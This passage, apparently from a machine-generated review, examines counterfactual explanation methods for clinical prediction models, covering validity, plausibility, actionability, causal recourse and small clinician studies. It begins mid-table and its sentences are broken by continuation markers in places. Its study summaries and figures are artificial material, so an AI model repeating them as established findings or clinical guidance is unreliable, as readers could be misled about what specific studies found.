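| SCGAN, weaker sparsity penalty | 100% | 2.88 | 0.172 | 61 minutes |

DiCE was far faster and almost always produced valid counterfactuals, but they were about three times as far from the original records, and some had values near the extremes of the data. Depending on one setting, SCGAN either changed fewer inputs than DiCE or succeeded more often, but not both.

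The methods' ranking could easily change with other patients. CounteRGAN's validity had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the five women. The text also gives CounteRGAN a validity of 92%, but the table lists that figure for SCGAN.

The five explanations show what would change a prediction from healthy to diabetic. Those in the breast cancer study likewise show what would make a low-risk patient high risk, and one of the two people in the heart disease study was healthy. Clinicians will usually want explanations in the opposite direction, and a method's scores may differ between the two. For example, random search finds valid records more easily when the target class covers a large part of the input range.

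### What two changes can hide

Mamun and colleagues report perfect validity for DiCE, with 2.0 inputs changed on average, a distance of 2.258 from the original and a diversity of 3.945. They ran no other counterfactual method, so there is nothing to compare these figures with.

The diversity score of 3.945 is probably an average distance between alternatives; it cannot be a determinant, which never exceeds 1. If it uses the same scale as the 2.258, two alternatives can be at most 4.516 apart on average, because the distance between them is at most the sum of their distances from the original record. The score would then suggest that the alternatives mostly change different inputs or change the same inputs in opposite directions.

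One published example has a problem that none of the four scores can detect. A person ate a lunch with 1 g of fibre, and the model predicted high glucose. The counterfactual raises fibre to 5 g and keeps every other input the same, which changes the prediction to normal. But the inputs also include total carbohydrate, net carbohydrate and glycaemic load. Net carbohydrate is total carbohydrate minus fibre, and the researchers calculate glycaemic load from net carbohydrate, fat, protein and fibre, so fibre can't rise by 4 g while all the other inputs stay fixed. A consistent record would need at least three changes, and the model might not predict normal glucose for it.

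The other suggestion for this lunch was to walk for 39 minutes before eating instead of 9, without reducing the time spent sitting or standing. This counts as one change and is possible if the person gets up half an hour earlier.

In the gallstone study, Sarker and colleagues examined a person without gallstones whom the model had wrongly classified as having them. They let DiCE change three of the model's 13 inputs and asked for ten counterfactuals. All ten raise C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, from 0.6 to between 3.0 and 15.2. The ten are therefore versions of one idea, that more inflammation would make gallstones less likely. The study gives no validity, distance or diversity scores, but this list could have scored perfectly on validity and fairly well on diversity.

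The hepatitis C counterfactuals have similar oddities. One changes a patient's prediction from cirrhosis to healthy by raising albumin, which recovers when the liver does. But it also raises bilirubin by 2.2 standard deviations, although bilirubin tends to build up when the liver is failing. Another changes the same patient's prediction from cirrhosis to hepatitis by raising two liver enzymes, AST and GGT, by more than two standard deviations each. The researcher had limited every value to within 3.5 standard deviations of the mean, which excludes almost nothing, and describes the enzyme rises as movements towards the model's decision boundary, warning against reading them as treatment goals.

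### The same patient, twice

The hepatitis C study trained five models, and the consistency across models in its title refers to their SHAP rankings of the inputs. The three tree-based models ranked the inputs in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.92 to 0.96), while the other pairs of models agreed less (0.52 to 0.70). The study ran DiCE only on LightGBM, so it cannot show whether the models' counterfactuals agree. Emekçi's readmission models, which differed only in their random seed, had highly inconsistent counterfactuals.

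The study includes a small, unplanned test of how much DiCE's output varies between runs on a single model, a question Emekçi left open. The researcher could not fix DiCE's random seed and ran the same cirrhosis query twice, once for a table and once for a figure. The largest changes in the table are rises in albumin and bilirubin, but all four counterfactuals in the figure leave both essentially unchanged. Two of the four alter only ALT, cholesterol, creatinine and protein, one mainly lowers AST, and one mainly lowers GGT.

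This example covers only one patient, and random search is expected to vary between runs. But a doctor who ran the program twice could have received different explanations for the same prediction. A clinical comparison that runs each method only once cannot distinguish differences between methods from differences between runs.

### Genetic search for two diseases

A change that lowers the risk of one disease can raise the risk of another. Mohanty et al. therefore trained one model for stroke and one for diabetes, and used NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm behind MOC's selection step, to minimise both predicted risks. They show results for only one user, a 32-year-old unmarried man, with populations of 500 to 2,000 candidates and 20 or 40 generations.

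The search lowered the predicted risk of stroke to about 1 in 100,000 and of diabetes to between 4 and 70 in 100,000. But in the records behind all six recommendations that the researchers print in full, the man smokes and has hypertension and heart disease. His insulin is between 670 and 693, about four times the values in Wachter and colleagues' diabetes examples. The records also set his diabetes pedigree score, which summarises family history and which no one can change.

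No doctor would believe that a smoker with heart disease has almost no risk of stroke. The search probably found a region where the models are badly wrong. It minimizes the two risks, with a penalty for lowering one at the expense of the other, but nothing in its objectives rewards staying close to the man's actual record. A genetic search with that goal will favor model errors, because a predicted risk that is wrongly low scores as an excellent solution. An ordinary counterfactual search has some protection, since it can stop just past the threshold and is penalized for every unit of distance from the original record.

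The diabetes model has a further problem with this user. Its training data are the Pima records, which cover only women.

The reported accuracy of the diabetes models may also be too high. The researchers state that they held back 20% of the data for testing, which would be about 154 of the 768 women. But all six accuracies, such as 0.845 and 0.725, fit a test set of 200, or 20% of 1,000. The data contain 500 women without diabetes and 268 with it, so the researchers probably added copies or artificial cases to bring the smaller group up to 500 before they split the data. Near-copies of the same woman's record could then have appeared in both the training and test sets and inflated the accuracy.

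The experiments that remove parts of the system raise more doubts. Removing the database query that fetches the user's details supposedly lowers the stroke model's accuracy from 98.0% to 95.4%, although the query plays no part in training or testing that model. Another row gives a P value of 0.006 for the difference between two diabetes accuracies that are both 84.5%, but identical averages cannot produce a significant difference.

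The study gives no complete original record, so readers can't tell how many inputs the search changed or how far it moved them. The study shows that a genetic search can handle two models at once, but not that the search's recommendations are better than those of any other method.

### Random against genetic search

None of these studies compares random and genetic search on the same patients, and such comparisons seem to be rare, so the general benchmarks remain the best guide. In them, DiCE's random search changed far fewer inputs than its genetic search, which has known coding errors. The heart disease result for MOC does not contradict this, because MOC is a different genetic search and was compared there with methods that use real records.

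Developers of clinical systems often rely on general benchmarks too. *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system*, a 2024 study of heart attack patients, uses DiCE partly because a benchmark found its counterfactuals diverse and partly because it can handle categorical variables such as sex. General benchmarks are a reasonable starting point, but a ranking based on income and credit data may not hold for correlated laboratory values. The 2022 type 2 diabetes study *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* compares its new method with SHAP and with DiCE, the only other counterfactual method it tests.

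Newer work compares more methods. *Counterfactual Modeling With Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design* (2026) compares language models with DiCE, NICE and CFNOW on health sensor data. Its validity formula counts only the counterfactuals a method returns, so a method can score higher by returning none for difficult patients.

CFNOW could help isolate the effect of the search method. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) explains that CFNOW first finds any record that changes the prediction, then refines it, and that it comes in greedy and random versions. Running both versions on the same patients would keep the rest of the software constant. DiCE's random and genetic methods would allow the same comparison once someone corrects the code for the genetic method.

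Such a test would need more patients than any of the studies above explained. Detecting a difference between 90% and 95% validity at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would need about 430 patients per method, or fewer if every method explained the same patients. Random search is fast enough for this. In the hepatitis C study, DiCE took 0.22 seconds to find four counterfactuals for one patient, so 430 patients would take about a minute and a half.

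## Would acting on the proposed change help the patient?

The scores compared so far measure how well a search program finds changes to a patient's record that alter a model's prediction. A doctor who lowers the invented patient's glucose to 5.4 wants the patient to stay healthy, but counterfactual A shows only that the model's score would fall to 0.92. The patient benefits only if the altered record describes a person who could exist, someone can make the change, and the patient's health then changes as the model predicts.

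### Could the altered record exist?

Validity, sparsity and redundancy don't measure plausibility, which is whether the altered record resembles those of real patients. Suppose another model predicts heart disease from four blood fats, all in mmol/L. A patient has a total cholesterol of 5.0, an LDL of 3.0, an HDL of 1.2 and triglycerides of 1.76. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, HDL and a third part that laboratories estimate by dividing triglycerides by 2.2, which here gives 0.8. A search finds that raising HDL to 2.0 changes the model's prediction to low risk.

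This counterfactual is valid, changes one input and has no redundant change. But the three parts now add up to 5.8 while the total is still 5.0, so a clinician would reject the record. Limits on single inputs wouldn't catch the problem, because each of the four values is ordinary.

Real searches also break the cholesterol rule. Lenatti (2026), in *Counterfactual-based Recommendations for Prevention of High-Prevalence Chronic Diseases*, ran DiCE on a model of Canadian primary care patients with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is above normal but below the diabetic range. The model predicts whether a patient will progress to diabetes or return to normal. For 56 patients predicted to develop diabetes, random search raised HDL by 0.50 on average, LDL by 0.15 and triglycerides by 0.36. From these changes, total cholesterol should have risen by about 0.8, but it rose by 0.11.

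The simplest measure of plausibility is the one that MOC uses, the distance to the nearest real record or the average distance to the nearest few. Another measure, yNN, comes from the CARLA benchmark and looks at whether the model treats the neighbours in the same way:

$$\text{yNN} = 1 - \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j \in \text{kNN}(x'_i)} \left|h(x'_i) - h(x_j)\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of counterfactuals, kNN(*x′*) is the set of *k* real records nearest to counterfactual *x′*, and *h* is the predicted class, 0 or 1. For one counterfactual, yNN is the share of its neighbours that the model puts in the same class as the counterfactual. Suppose these are the five real records nearest to counterfactual A (glucose 5.4, BMI 31, pressure 140), with distances in MADs.

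| Glucose | BMI | Pressure | Distance from A | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 31 | 143 | 0.70 | 0.82 | Low risk |
| 5.5 | 30 | 138 | 0.73 | 0.86 | Low risk |
| 5.6 | 31 | 144 | 0.80 | 1.16 | High risk |
| 5.7 | 30 | 140 | 0.93 | 1.06 | High risk |
| 5.4 | 33 | 136 | 1.07 | 1.04 | High risk |

A looks like an ordinary patient, since five real people are within about one MAD of it, but its yNN is only 0.4 because it lies close to the decision threshold. C has a yNN of 1.0 if its neighbours are equally close, because the score changes by at most 0.4 per MAD and C is 0.6 below the threshold. A record with the patient's own BMI and pressure but a glucose of 2.0, which is a medical emergency, would probably also have a yNN of 1.0, because its nearest neighbours would be people with the lowest glucose values in the data, whom the model places at low risk. This record does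 stand out on the distance measure, because no one in the invented population has a glucose below 4.0, so the nearest person is at least four MADs away. yNN therefore partly measures the margin from the threshold, and a paper that reports it should report the distance as well.

Distance has a weakness of its own. With a single neighbour, which is MOC's default, a counterfactual can score well because it lies next to one odd record, such as a typing error. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *COUNTARFACTUALS*, therefore estimate how common such records are, using an adversarial random forest. The program first makes a fake dataset by drawing each input separately, and trains a random forest to tell the fake records from the real ones. It then draws new fake values from within the leaves of that forest (the small groups into which each tree sorts the records), which makes the fakes more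 realistic. It repeats these steps until the forest can no longer tell the difference. The estimated density of a record *x* is

$$\hat p(x) = \sum_{l:\,x \in X_l} \pi_l \prod_{j} \hat p_{l,j}(x_j)$$

The sum runs over the leaves that contain the record, π is the share of real records in each leaf, and the product multiplies the densities of the individual inputs within that leaf.

The researchers tested the measure on synthetic datasets with up to 20 inputs, for which they knew the true density. The median rank correlation with the true density was 0.84 for the forest, a clear improvement on 0.69 for the distance to the nearest records. But nobody knows the true density of patient records, and real data may contain relationships that the synthetic sets lack. The formula also treats inputs as independent within each leaf, so the forest could learn the cholesterol rule only by splitting the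 data very finely. For a rule that clinicians already know, a direct check is simpler and exact.

More plausible counterfactuals tended to lie farther from the original record and to change more inputs. In one example, a search looked for changes that would give some low-rated Taiwanese coffee beans a high rating. One result moved the farm to Colombia and replaced the Typica variety with Caturra, the most common variety among the Colombian records. The new record is realistic and could help a company choose where to buy beans, but a farmer in Taiwan could not act on it.

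### Can anyone bring the change about?

A counterfactual is actionable if its changes concern things that a patient or clinician can influence. Without any rules, DiCE does not account for actionability. In Lenatti's tests, random search changed the patient's age in 12.5% of cases, and genetic search changed the recorded sex in 5.4%.

Lenatti then added rules that kept age and sex fixed. Some inputs could change in only one direction. A smoker could become a former smoker but not someone who had never smoked, and a patient could gain a chronic diagnosis but not lose one. Each measurement also had a permitted range, such as 1.0 to 2.0 for HDL and 15 to 35 for BMI. Under these rules, DiCE still found a counterfactual for about 97% of patients.

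Clinical ranges limit a feature's final value but not how much it may change. Within these ranges, random search lowered BMI by an average of 9.5 points across the 56 patients. BMI fell by more than 5% in only 29 patients, so the average reduction among those 29 must have been about 18 points. For someone 1.75 m tall, that is about 55 kg. It would lower a BMI of 33 to 15, which is severely underweight and also the lower limit of the permitted range.

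The ranges also shifted the problem from HDL to BMI. Before Lenatti applied them, the same search lowered BMI by 4.7 points and made larger changes to HDL. With HDL limited, the search relied more on BMI. Limiting the size of each change would help more, and the limits could come from trial results. Elsewhere in the thesis, Lenatti simulated a lifestyle programme using the average falls in BMI and glucose from a large diabetes prevention trial.

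The thesis also ran DiCE's random, genetic and gradient searches on the same patients, a comparison missing from the clinical studies of search methods. Under the clinical ranges, the searches changed 1.32, 1.36 and 1.39 inputs on average, without the wide gap between random and genetic search seen in the general benchmarks. However, Lenatti kept only the patients for whom all 18 combinations of settings produced an answer, and these may have been the easier cases.

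### Past measurements and future treatment

A patient's record describes the past, so if the invented patient's glucose was 6.5 this morning, no one can change that. Counterfactual A is useful when read as describing a later record. If glucose were 5.4 in that record and the other inputs had not changed, the model would predict low risk.

The problem is worse when the model uses a series of measurements. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, argue that most programs treat each time point as a separate input. Such a program might lower one glucose reading in the middle of a day and leave the others unchanged. If the patient had eaten less carbohydrate at lunch, the later readings would have changed too, so the altered record describes a day that could not have happened. Chukwu and colleagues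 propose changing the behaviour at one point, modelling its effect on the rest of the series, and only then making a new prediction. They also want counterfactuals to describe sustained actions towards a goal, since patients improve through weeks of treatment.

Their December 2025 paper tested how small measurement variations affect counterfactuals. Four programs produced counterfactuals for 100 heartbeat recordings, each with 96 time points. The researchers added random noise to the recordings and to the valid counterfactuals, then ran the model again. With noise at 20% of a recording's standard deviation, the model's confidence hardly changed for the originals but generally fell for the counterfactuals. With noise at 40%, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two programs, NG-CF and TSEvo, kept their new prediction. The model still classified more than 65% of the originals correctly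 with noise at 120%.

CoMTE's counterfactuals withstood the 20% noise best. The program makes them by replacing whole channels of a recording with those of a real recording from the other class. These heartbeats have only one channel, so CoMTE returned another person's heartbeat, which is robust but doesn't suggest anything the patient could do.

The experiment shows that these counterfactuals are fragile, which agrees with the earlier findings about records close to a decision boundary. It gives less support to the main argument. None of the four programs models the effect of an action over time, so the experiment cannot show that doing so would help. It also tests changes to the shape of a heartbeat, which patients cannot choose. The argument rests mainly on the reasoning that a patient cannot carry out a proposed change if its consequences are left out, and that reasoning is sound.

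*Applying Counterfactual Explanations and Multivariate Forecasting to Medical Prediction Tasks* (Meyer, 2025) describes a method that changes future treatment instead of past measurements. The method forecasts the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes for the next 30 minutes. If the forecast leaves the safe range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, the method adjusts the planned insulin, carbohydrate and exercise until the new forecast fits a target path or the method reaches its attempt limit. Penalties keep the plan close to sequences that have occurred before and discourage changes at times when no meal or dose is due.

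The thesis's abstract gives a better result than its tables. According to the abstract, the best model kept 78% of values within the limits by changing the inputs by 1.5% on average. In the results, the figures are 43.5% and about 6%. Another table gives the average change in carbohydrate as 21, although the step-by-step results average about 3. The three other models kept fewer than 6% of values within the limits. One of them, N-BEATS, was the most accurate forecaster, so accurate forecasts did not guarantee useful plans.

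Some plans would also worry a diabetes specialist. In the main example, the counterfactual raises glucose from a normal 80–85 mg/dL to about 140. The 30-minute window is also too short to show the full effect of injected mealtime insulin, which usually acts most strongly an hour or more after the dose. A plan that looks right at 30 minutes could therefore cause dangerously low glucose later. Chukwu and colleagues describe the same fault, except that here the missing consequences come after the forecast ends.

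The second half of Meyer's thesis covers models that predict death in patients with a form of heart failure. The models for both women and men were at least 93% accurate but identified none of the patients who died. Any predicted death that a counterfactual reversed would therefore have been a false alarm. The counterfactuals also changed measurements rather than treatments. One model changed women's heart rates by an average of 367% and men's troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, by 40%. Doctors can treat the damage, but lowering troponin itself does not repair the heart.

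### Would the outcome follow the prediction?

A prediction model learns which measurements are associated with an outcome, but changing a measurement through treatment may not change the outcome. Suppose a blood marker is high in most smokers, and smoking causes heart attacks but the marker does not. The groups in an invented population of 2,000, and their risks of a heart attack, are as follows.

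| Group | Marker high | Marker low |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 800 people, 20% risk | 200 people, 20% risk |
| Non-smokers | 200 people, 5% risk | 800 people, 5% risk |
| Everyone | 1,000 people, 17% risk | 1,000 people, 8% risk |

A model that uses the marker but not smoking as an input predicts a risk of 17% for high-marker patients and 8% for low-marker patients, and both figures are correct. If the clinic's threshold is 10%, a counterfactual search for a high-marker patient will return "your marker would have to be low". This counterfactual is valid, sparse and plausible, and a drug can make the change. But lowering the marker in all 1,000 high-marker patients would leave their risk at 17%, because the drug would not change their smoking.

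Researchers in causal inference write the two quantities differently. P(heart attack | marker low) is the risk among people who happen to have a low marker, 8%. P(heart attack | do(marker low)) is the risk if someone set everyone's marker to low, 12.5%, which is the same as the population's risk before the drug. An ordinary counterfactual explanation uses the first quantity, but a treatment decision should be based on the second.

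People with high blood levels of homocysteine, an amino acid, have more heart attacks. Folic acid lowers the level by about a quarter, but large trials found no matching fall in heart attacks.

Past treatment can even reverse the link between a condition and an outcome. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. A counterfactual from that model could have been "you would be low risk if you had asthma". A rule like Lenatti's, under which patients can gain a diagnosis but not lose one, would have allowed this counterfactual.

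Lenatti's results contain a milder version of this problem. DiCE's counterfactuals raised LDL cholesterol more often than they lowered it, although higher LDL is bad for the heart. Patients who progressed to diabetes had a lower median LDL than those who recovered (2.89 against 3.05), and more of them took cholesterol-lowering drugs (44% against 33%). Lenatti attributes the suggested increases to these drugs. Some of the link between the drugs and diabetes may be causal, since statins slightly raise the risk of diabetes, but a patient who stopped taking them to follow the explanation would have a higher risk of heart disease.

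The model was right for 79% of the test patients, but 77% of all the patients returned to normal, so predicting recovery for everyone would have done almost as well.

### Acting through a causal graph

Causal recourse looks for an action that would lead to a record with a better prediction, instead of looking only for such a record. It needs a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one input to another means that changing the first changes the second, and an equation for the size of each effect.

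Suppose, as before, that each point of BMI raises the invented patient's blood pressure by 2.5 mmHg, and that it also raises glucose by 0.1 mmol/L. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what the graph does not explain about this patient. A BMI of 31 accounts for 77.5 of the patient's pressure of 140, so 62.5 comes from other causes. By the same reasoning, 3.4 of the glucose does.
2. Carry out the action, here lowering BMI to 27.
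3. Recalculate everything that depends on BMI, keeping the other causes as they were. Pressure becomes 130 and glucose 6.1.

| Action | Glucose | BMI | Pressure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 31 | 140 | 1.80 |
| Lower BMI, ignoring its effects | 6.5 | 27 | 140 | 1.40 |
| Lower BMI, including its effects | 6.1 | 27 | 130 | 0.88 |
| Lower glucose with a drug (A) | 5.4 | 31 | 140 | 0.92 |
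| The same, if the drug adds one BMI point | 5.4 | 32 | 142.5 | 1.07 |

Without the graph, weight loss alone would have to take the patient's BMI below 23, a loss of about 25 kg at a height of 1.75 m. With the graph, a BMI just under 27.5 is enough, a loss of about 11 kg. The graph can also rule out an action. Some diabetes drugs cause weight gain, and in the last row a gain of one BMI point makes counterfactual A fail.

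Sparsity again counts one weight loss as several changes, so lowering BMI to 27 scores worse than A. Chukwu and colleagues point out that the size of a change to a record can therefore differ greatly from the effort of making that change in the real world.

Lenatti tested the approach by applying CEILS on top of DiCE. CEILS follows the three steps above, using neural networks as the equations and DiCE to choose the action. The average number of changed inputs rose from about 1.3 to about 9 with random search. A "causal feasibility" score, the share of counterfactuals that respect known directions of effect, rose from 72% to 91%. Lenatti calculated this score against another causal model, so it measures agreement between models, not patient outcomes.

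The individual changes are less reassuring. Under the clinical ranges, the causal version changed whether the patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in 66% of cases. Only 6% of the patients who progressed to diabetes had COPD, so most of these counterfactuals must have added the disease. The causal version also lowered BMI by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 9.5 without the graph. If weight loss improves the other measurements, an accurate graph should make a smaller fall sufficient.

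Part of the trouble is how much a causal method has to know:

- The graph must contain every common cause of its inputs. Lenatti's data lacked diet, exercise and family history.
- The equations must be accurate. The networks for blood pressure, smoking and HDL had much larger errors than the rest, and estimation errors shifted even the patients' fixed ages slightly.
- The effects must hold for this patient and last as long as the prediction does.

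A graph of the inputs also doesn't change how the classifier makes its prediction. CEILS works out how weight loss affects glucose and cholesterol, but the original classifier, which learned from associations, still turns those values into a prediction. In the smoking example, the program could model the marker perfectly and the classifier would still give a better prediction when the marker was lowered. Dandl and colleagues make a related distinction between improving the outcome itself and gaining acceptance from a particular model. A method meant to guide treatment needs a causal model of the disease as well as of the inputs.

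Lenatti's thesis tries this in two other ways. One estimates the effect of the simulated lifestyle programme on diabetes itself. The data were not enough to determine a single value, so the thesis gives a range, whose lower end is a 15.1% fall in new cases. The other uses equations for how insulin and glucose interact to simulate people over five years under different exercise plans, the kind of sustained action that Chukwu and colleagues ask for. Some simulated people avoided diabetes on a better plan, but others developed it on every plan tested. An ordinary counterfactual search would very probably still find a change that makes the prediction favourable for the people in the second group. However, the equations leave out age, sex and diet, and no trial has yet tested the plans.

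### Checking the model instead

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the main counterfactual methods and concluded that they lack a basis in causal theory and can pass on spurious correlations. They argue that such explanations therefore can't give a human expert a causal understanding of a decision. This is a valid criticism of using the explanations as treatment advice. But a spurious correlation in an explanation can accurately reflect what the model has learned, which a developer needs to know. Chou and colleagues mention X-ray models that had learned to detect a metal token placed by the technicians. An explanation showing that the prediction changes when the token disappears would be very useful to the hospital, even though the patient couldn't benefit from acting on it.

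Treatment advice and model checking need different settings. For treatment advice, the program should keep sex, age and diagnoses fixed and limit how far the other inputs can move. When the program is used to check the model, these rules hide faults. If the pneumonia program had been unable to alter diagnoses, it would never have produced the asthma explanation, and the developers might have missed the error. Implausible records can also be informative, because they show how the model behaves on the unusual patients it will eventually be used for. Chukwu and colleagues warn that a technique that works well for debugging may mislead people when it supplies recommendations, so a hospital should decide which purpose it has in mind before choosing the settings.

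Lenatti's LDL result shows how such a check works. The explanations recommended a medically odd change, which prompted a look at the treatment records and suggested a likely reason. Finding the problem this way depended on knowing that higher LDL is harmful and that many of these patients took statins. A spurious link through a less familiar measurement could easily have looked like good advice.

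## How do clinicians judge and use counterfactual explanations?

Spotting a bad explanation takes clinical knowledge, so several research groups have shown counterfactuals to doctors and nurses and asked what they thought. These studies were small, with 3 to 39 participants. Most participants said they understood the explanations, but many preferred another kind of explanation, and valid counterfactuals often did not convince them.

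### Counterfactuals beside other explanations

Brown and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. Each participant judged five patients whom the deterioration model put at high risk. The researchers made these cases by altering some measurements in real records so that the patients looked sicker, and a clinician on the team checked that the results were realistic. For each case, participants saw the patient's data and then three explanations in random order: an attribution, a counterfactual, and a rule, meaning a short list of conditions that are enough to produce the prediction.

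The counterfactuals came from CoMTE, which takes values from real records, and changed 3.8 of the 55 inputs on average. After each explanation, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "this increased my trust" on a scale from −2 to +2. They could also revise their list of the five inputs that mattered most.

| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
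| Trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understanding of the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the top-five list | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

All the ratings are above neutral, so by the clinicians' own account the counterfactuals helped. Attribution scored highest in every row. After adjustment for other factors, it led counterfactuals by about 0.2 points on the three ratings, equivalent to one participant in five rating it one step higher. At the end of the survey, participants rated each type of explanation in general, and attribution's lead was statistically significant only for influence. The counterfactuals' influence score in these final ratings was 0.21, which was not significantly different from zero.

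The written comments on counterfactuals were harsher, with 15 of 23 negative, four positive and four mixed, while 15 of 24 comments on attribution were positive. Yet 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, the same number as included attribution.

The design favoured attribution in two ways. The attribution display showed its own top five inputs plus any others in the counterfactual or the rule, so it always contained more information about which inputs mattered. The ranking task also asked for the most important inputs, which an attribution lists directly and a counterfactual does not.

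The counterfactuals also had problems. They aimed for a risk score below the 95th percentile, but a patient at the 94th percentile would still worry a nurse. The published example lowers the patient's heart rate, breathing rate and concentration of delivered oxygen, and raises their blood pressure. Sicker patients need more oxygen, so the model links higher oxygen with higher risk, but turning the oxygen down could harm the patient. Brown and colleagues published only the counts of comments, so it isn't clear whether participants disliked this kind of problem.

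All five patients were high risk according to both the model and the clinician who checked them, so the study can't show whether a counterfactual helps anyone notice a wrong prediction. This matters because earlier studies, as Brown and colleagues point out, found that explanations can worsen decisions when the model is wrong.

In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) asked what information doctors want from a diagnostic program. Six Dutch paediatricians read about an invented seven-year-old girl with signs of ADHD and rated 20 pieces of information from 1 to 5. All six gave a 4 or 5 to seven of the items, including the evidence for and against the diagnosis, the program's certainty and its record on similar cases. The counterfactual item, the likely diagnosis if one input had been different, was among the five with a median rating of 3 or lower in at least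 one situation.

The paediatricians rated two related items higher. The value at which an input would change the diagnosis had a median rating above 3. The information that would make the diagnosis more certain was one of the seven top-rated items. It is also a "what if", but about evidence that the doctor doesn't yet have. This suggests that the paediatricians cared less about a hypothetical patient than about where the diagnosis would change and what to find out next.

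The same six doctors later rated mock-up screens for each kind of information. One of them did not find the counterfactual screen understandable. The screens were not based on a real model, and six people are too few to settle anything, especially as their preferences differed. When asked what they would include in their own explanations, one doctor gave the two counterfactual items a median rating of 4 and another gave them a median of 2.

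Counterfactual explanations may be easier to use for images than for time series, since a viewer can take in an altered X-ray at a glance but needs more effort to understand four altered time series. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (2021), a study of a chest X-ray classifier, counterfactual images were the only type of explanation that significantly improved users' understanding compared with no explanation.

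### Changes that look too small

In *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, Lenatti and colleagues asked clinicians about the size of the changes their method proposed. Their data cover 2,791 Canadian patients who later developed type 2 diabetes and the same number who did not. The method draws a closed region around each group and leaves patients in the overlap unclassified. It then spreads 10,000 points evenly through the low-risk region and returns the one nearest to the patient, keeping age and sex fixed.

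Every candidate already lies in the low-risk region, so validity is automatically 100%. Availability, the share of patients who get any counterfactual, is more informative. It was 99.6% for the basic version but only 65% for a stricter version, which shrinks the low-risk region until it contains at most 8% of the high-risk training patients.

The researchers report 62% for DiCE and conclude that their method is better. But DiCE was explaining a different model, a random forest that had wrongly classified about 20% of these patients as low risk, so they had no high-risk prediction to reverse. The stricter version, which produced the examples for the clinicians, did little better than 62%.

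Seven clinicians in Canada filled in the survey. Two worked in primary care, and the others in endocrinology, surgery, health informatics, emergency medicine and dermatology. The published results include two of the patients they judged, both with hypertension.

| Input | Woman, 63 | Her target | Man, 55 | His target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose (mmol/L) | 6.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| BMI | 28.7 | 25 | 44.1 | 40 |
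| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 133 | 114 | 157 | 134 |
| LDL (mmol/L) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| HDL (mmol/L) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Triglycerides (mmol/L) | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Total cholesterol (mmol/L) | 4.9 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

All seven clinicians agreed with the woman's targets. For the man, four agreed and three disagreed. The main objection was that a four-point drop in BMI was too small to lower the risk of someone so obese.

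This complaint arises because a search for the smallest change stops just past the threshold, so the patient it returns has almost the same real risk as someone just on the other side. In the invented model, patients with a glucose of 5.4 and 5.6 get different labels, but no doctor would treat them as different.

Requiring a margin helps. For the woman, the basic version gave targets of 5.3 for glucose and 124 for blood pressure, while the stricter version, with the margin, gave 4.5 and 114. The man's targets also came from the stricter version, but his BMI target was still higher than a doctor would want. This may have happened because the method's Euclidean distance tends to spread the change over many inputs, and he has to change five.

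Lenatti and colleagues defend the target. They wanted changes a patient could make fairly soon, and four points is still 9% of the man's BMI. The survey also set no time frame, so the clinicians may have had long-term goals in mind. The researchers have some support from the US Diabetes Prevention Program, a large trial in which a lifestyle programme that aimed for a 7% weight loss cut new cases of diabetes by 58%.

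The clinicians' approval does not prove that the counterfactuals are good either. All seven agreed with the woman's targets, although her HDL target is worse than her current value, since the researchers give more than 1.3 as optimal for women. The man's total cholesterol rises although none of its parts does, which breaks the cholesterol rule from the previous section. When asked which inputs mattered to them, all seven clinicians named BMI and five named glucose, but only two named HDL and none named total cholesterol.

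The seven clinicians also found it hard to assess risk from these records. Four judged an 84-year-old woman who went on to develop diabetes to be at minor risk, and three judged a 56-year-old man who did not develop it to be at moderate risk. Their ratings of a change show whether it looks reasonable to a doctor, but not whether it would prevent diabetes.

Some of the clinicians' other concerns would apply to any counterfactual. Patients with limited mobility may be unable to exercise enough to reach a target, and metformin, a common drug for lowering glucose, does not suit people with certain kidney, liver or heart problems. A patient with very high LDL may need that treated first, whatever the diabetes model predicts.

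### Valid but unconvincing

*Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals* (Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) compares validity directly with physicians' opinions. Its models use 48 hours of intensive care data to predict whether a patient will need a ventilator, or a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), in the next 24 hours. The idea came from hearing doctors reason in counterfactuals, for instance that they would have given a vasopressor if the blood pressure had been lower and falling.

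One study introduced CF-VAE, a variational autoencoder trained to return a similar record with the opposite prediction and few changes, and compared it with DiCE. Three physicians each judged 40 counterfactuals, ten from each method for each of two treatments, without knowing which method had produced them. A counterfactual passed if the physician was convinced that the prediction would be reversed for such a patient.

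| Prediction | Method | Valid | Convincing to physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | DiCE | 100% | 23% |
| Vasopressor | CF-VAE | 85% | 73% |
| Ventilator | DiCE | 100% | 40% |
| Ventilator | CF-VAE | 90% | 60% |

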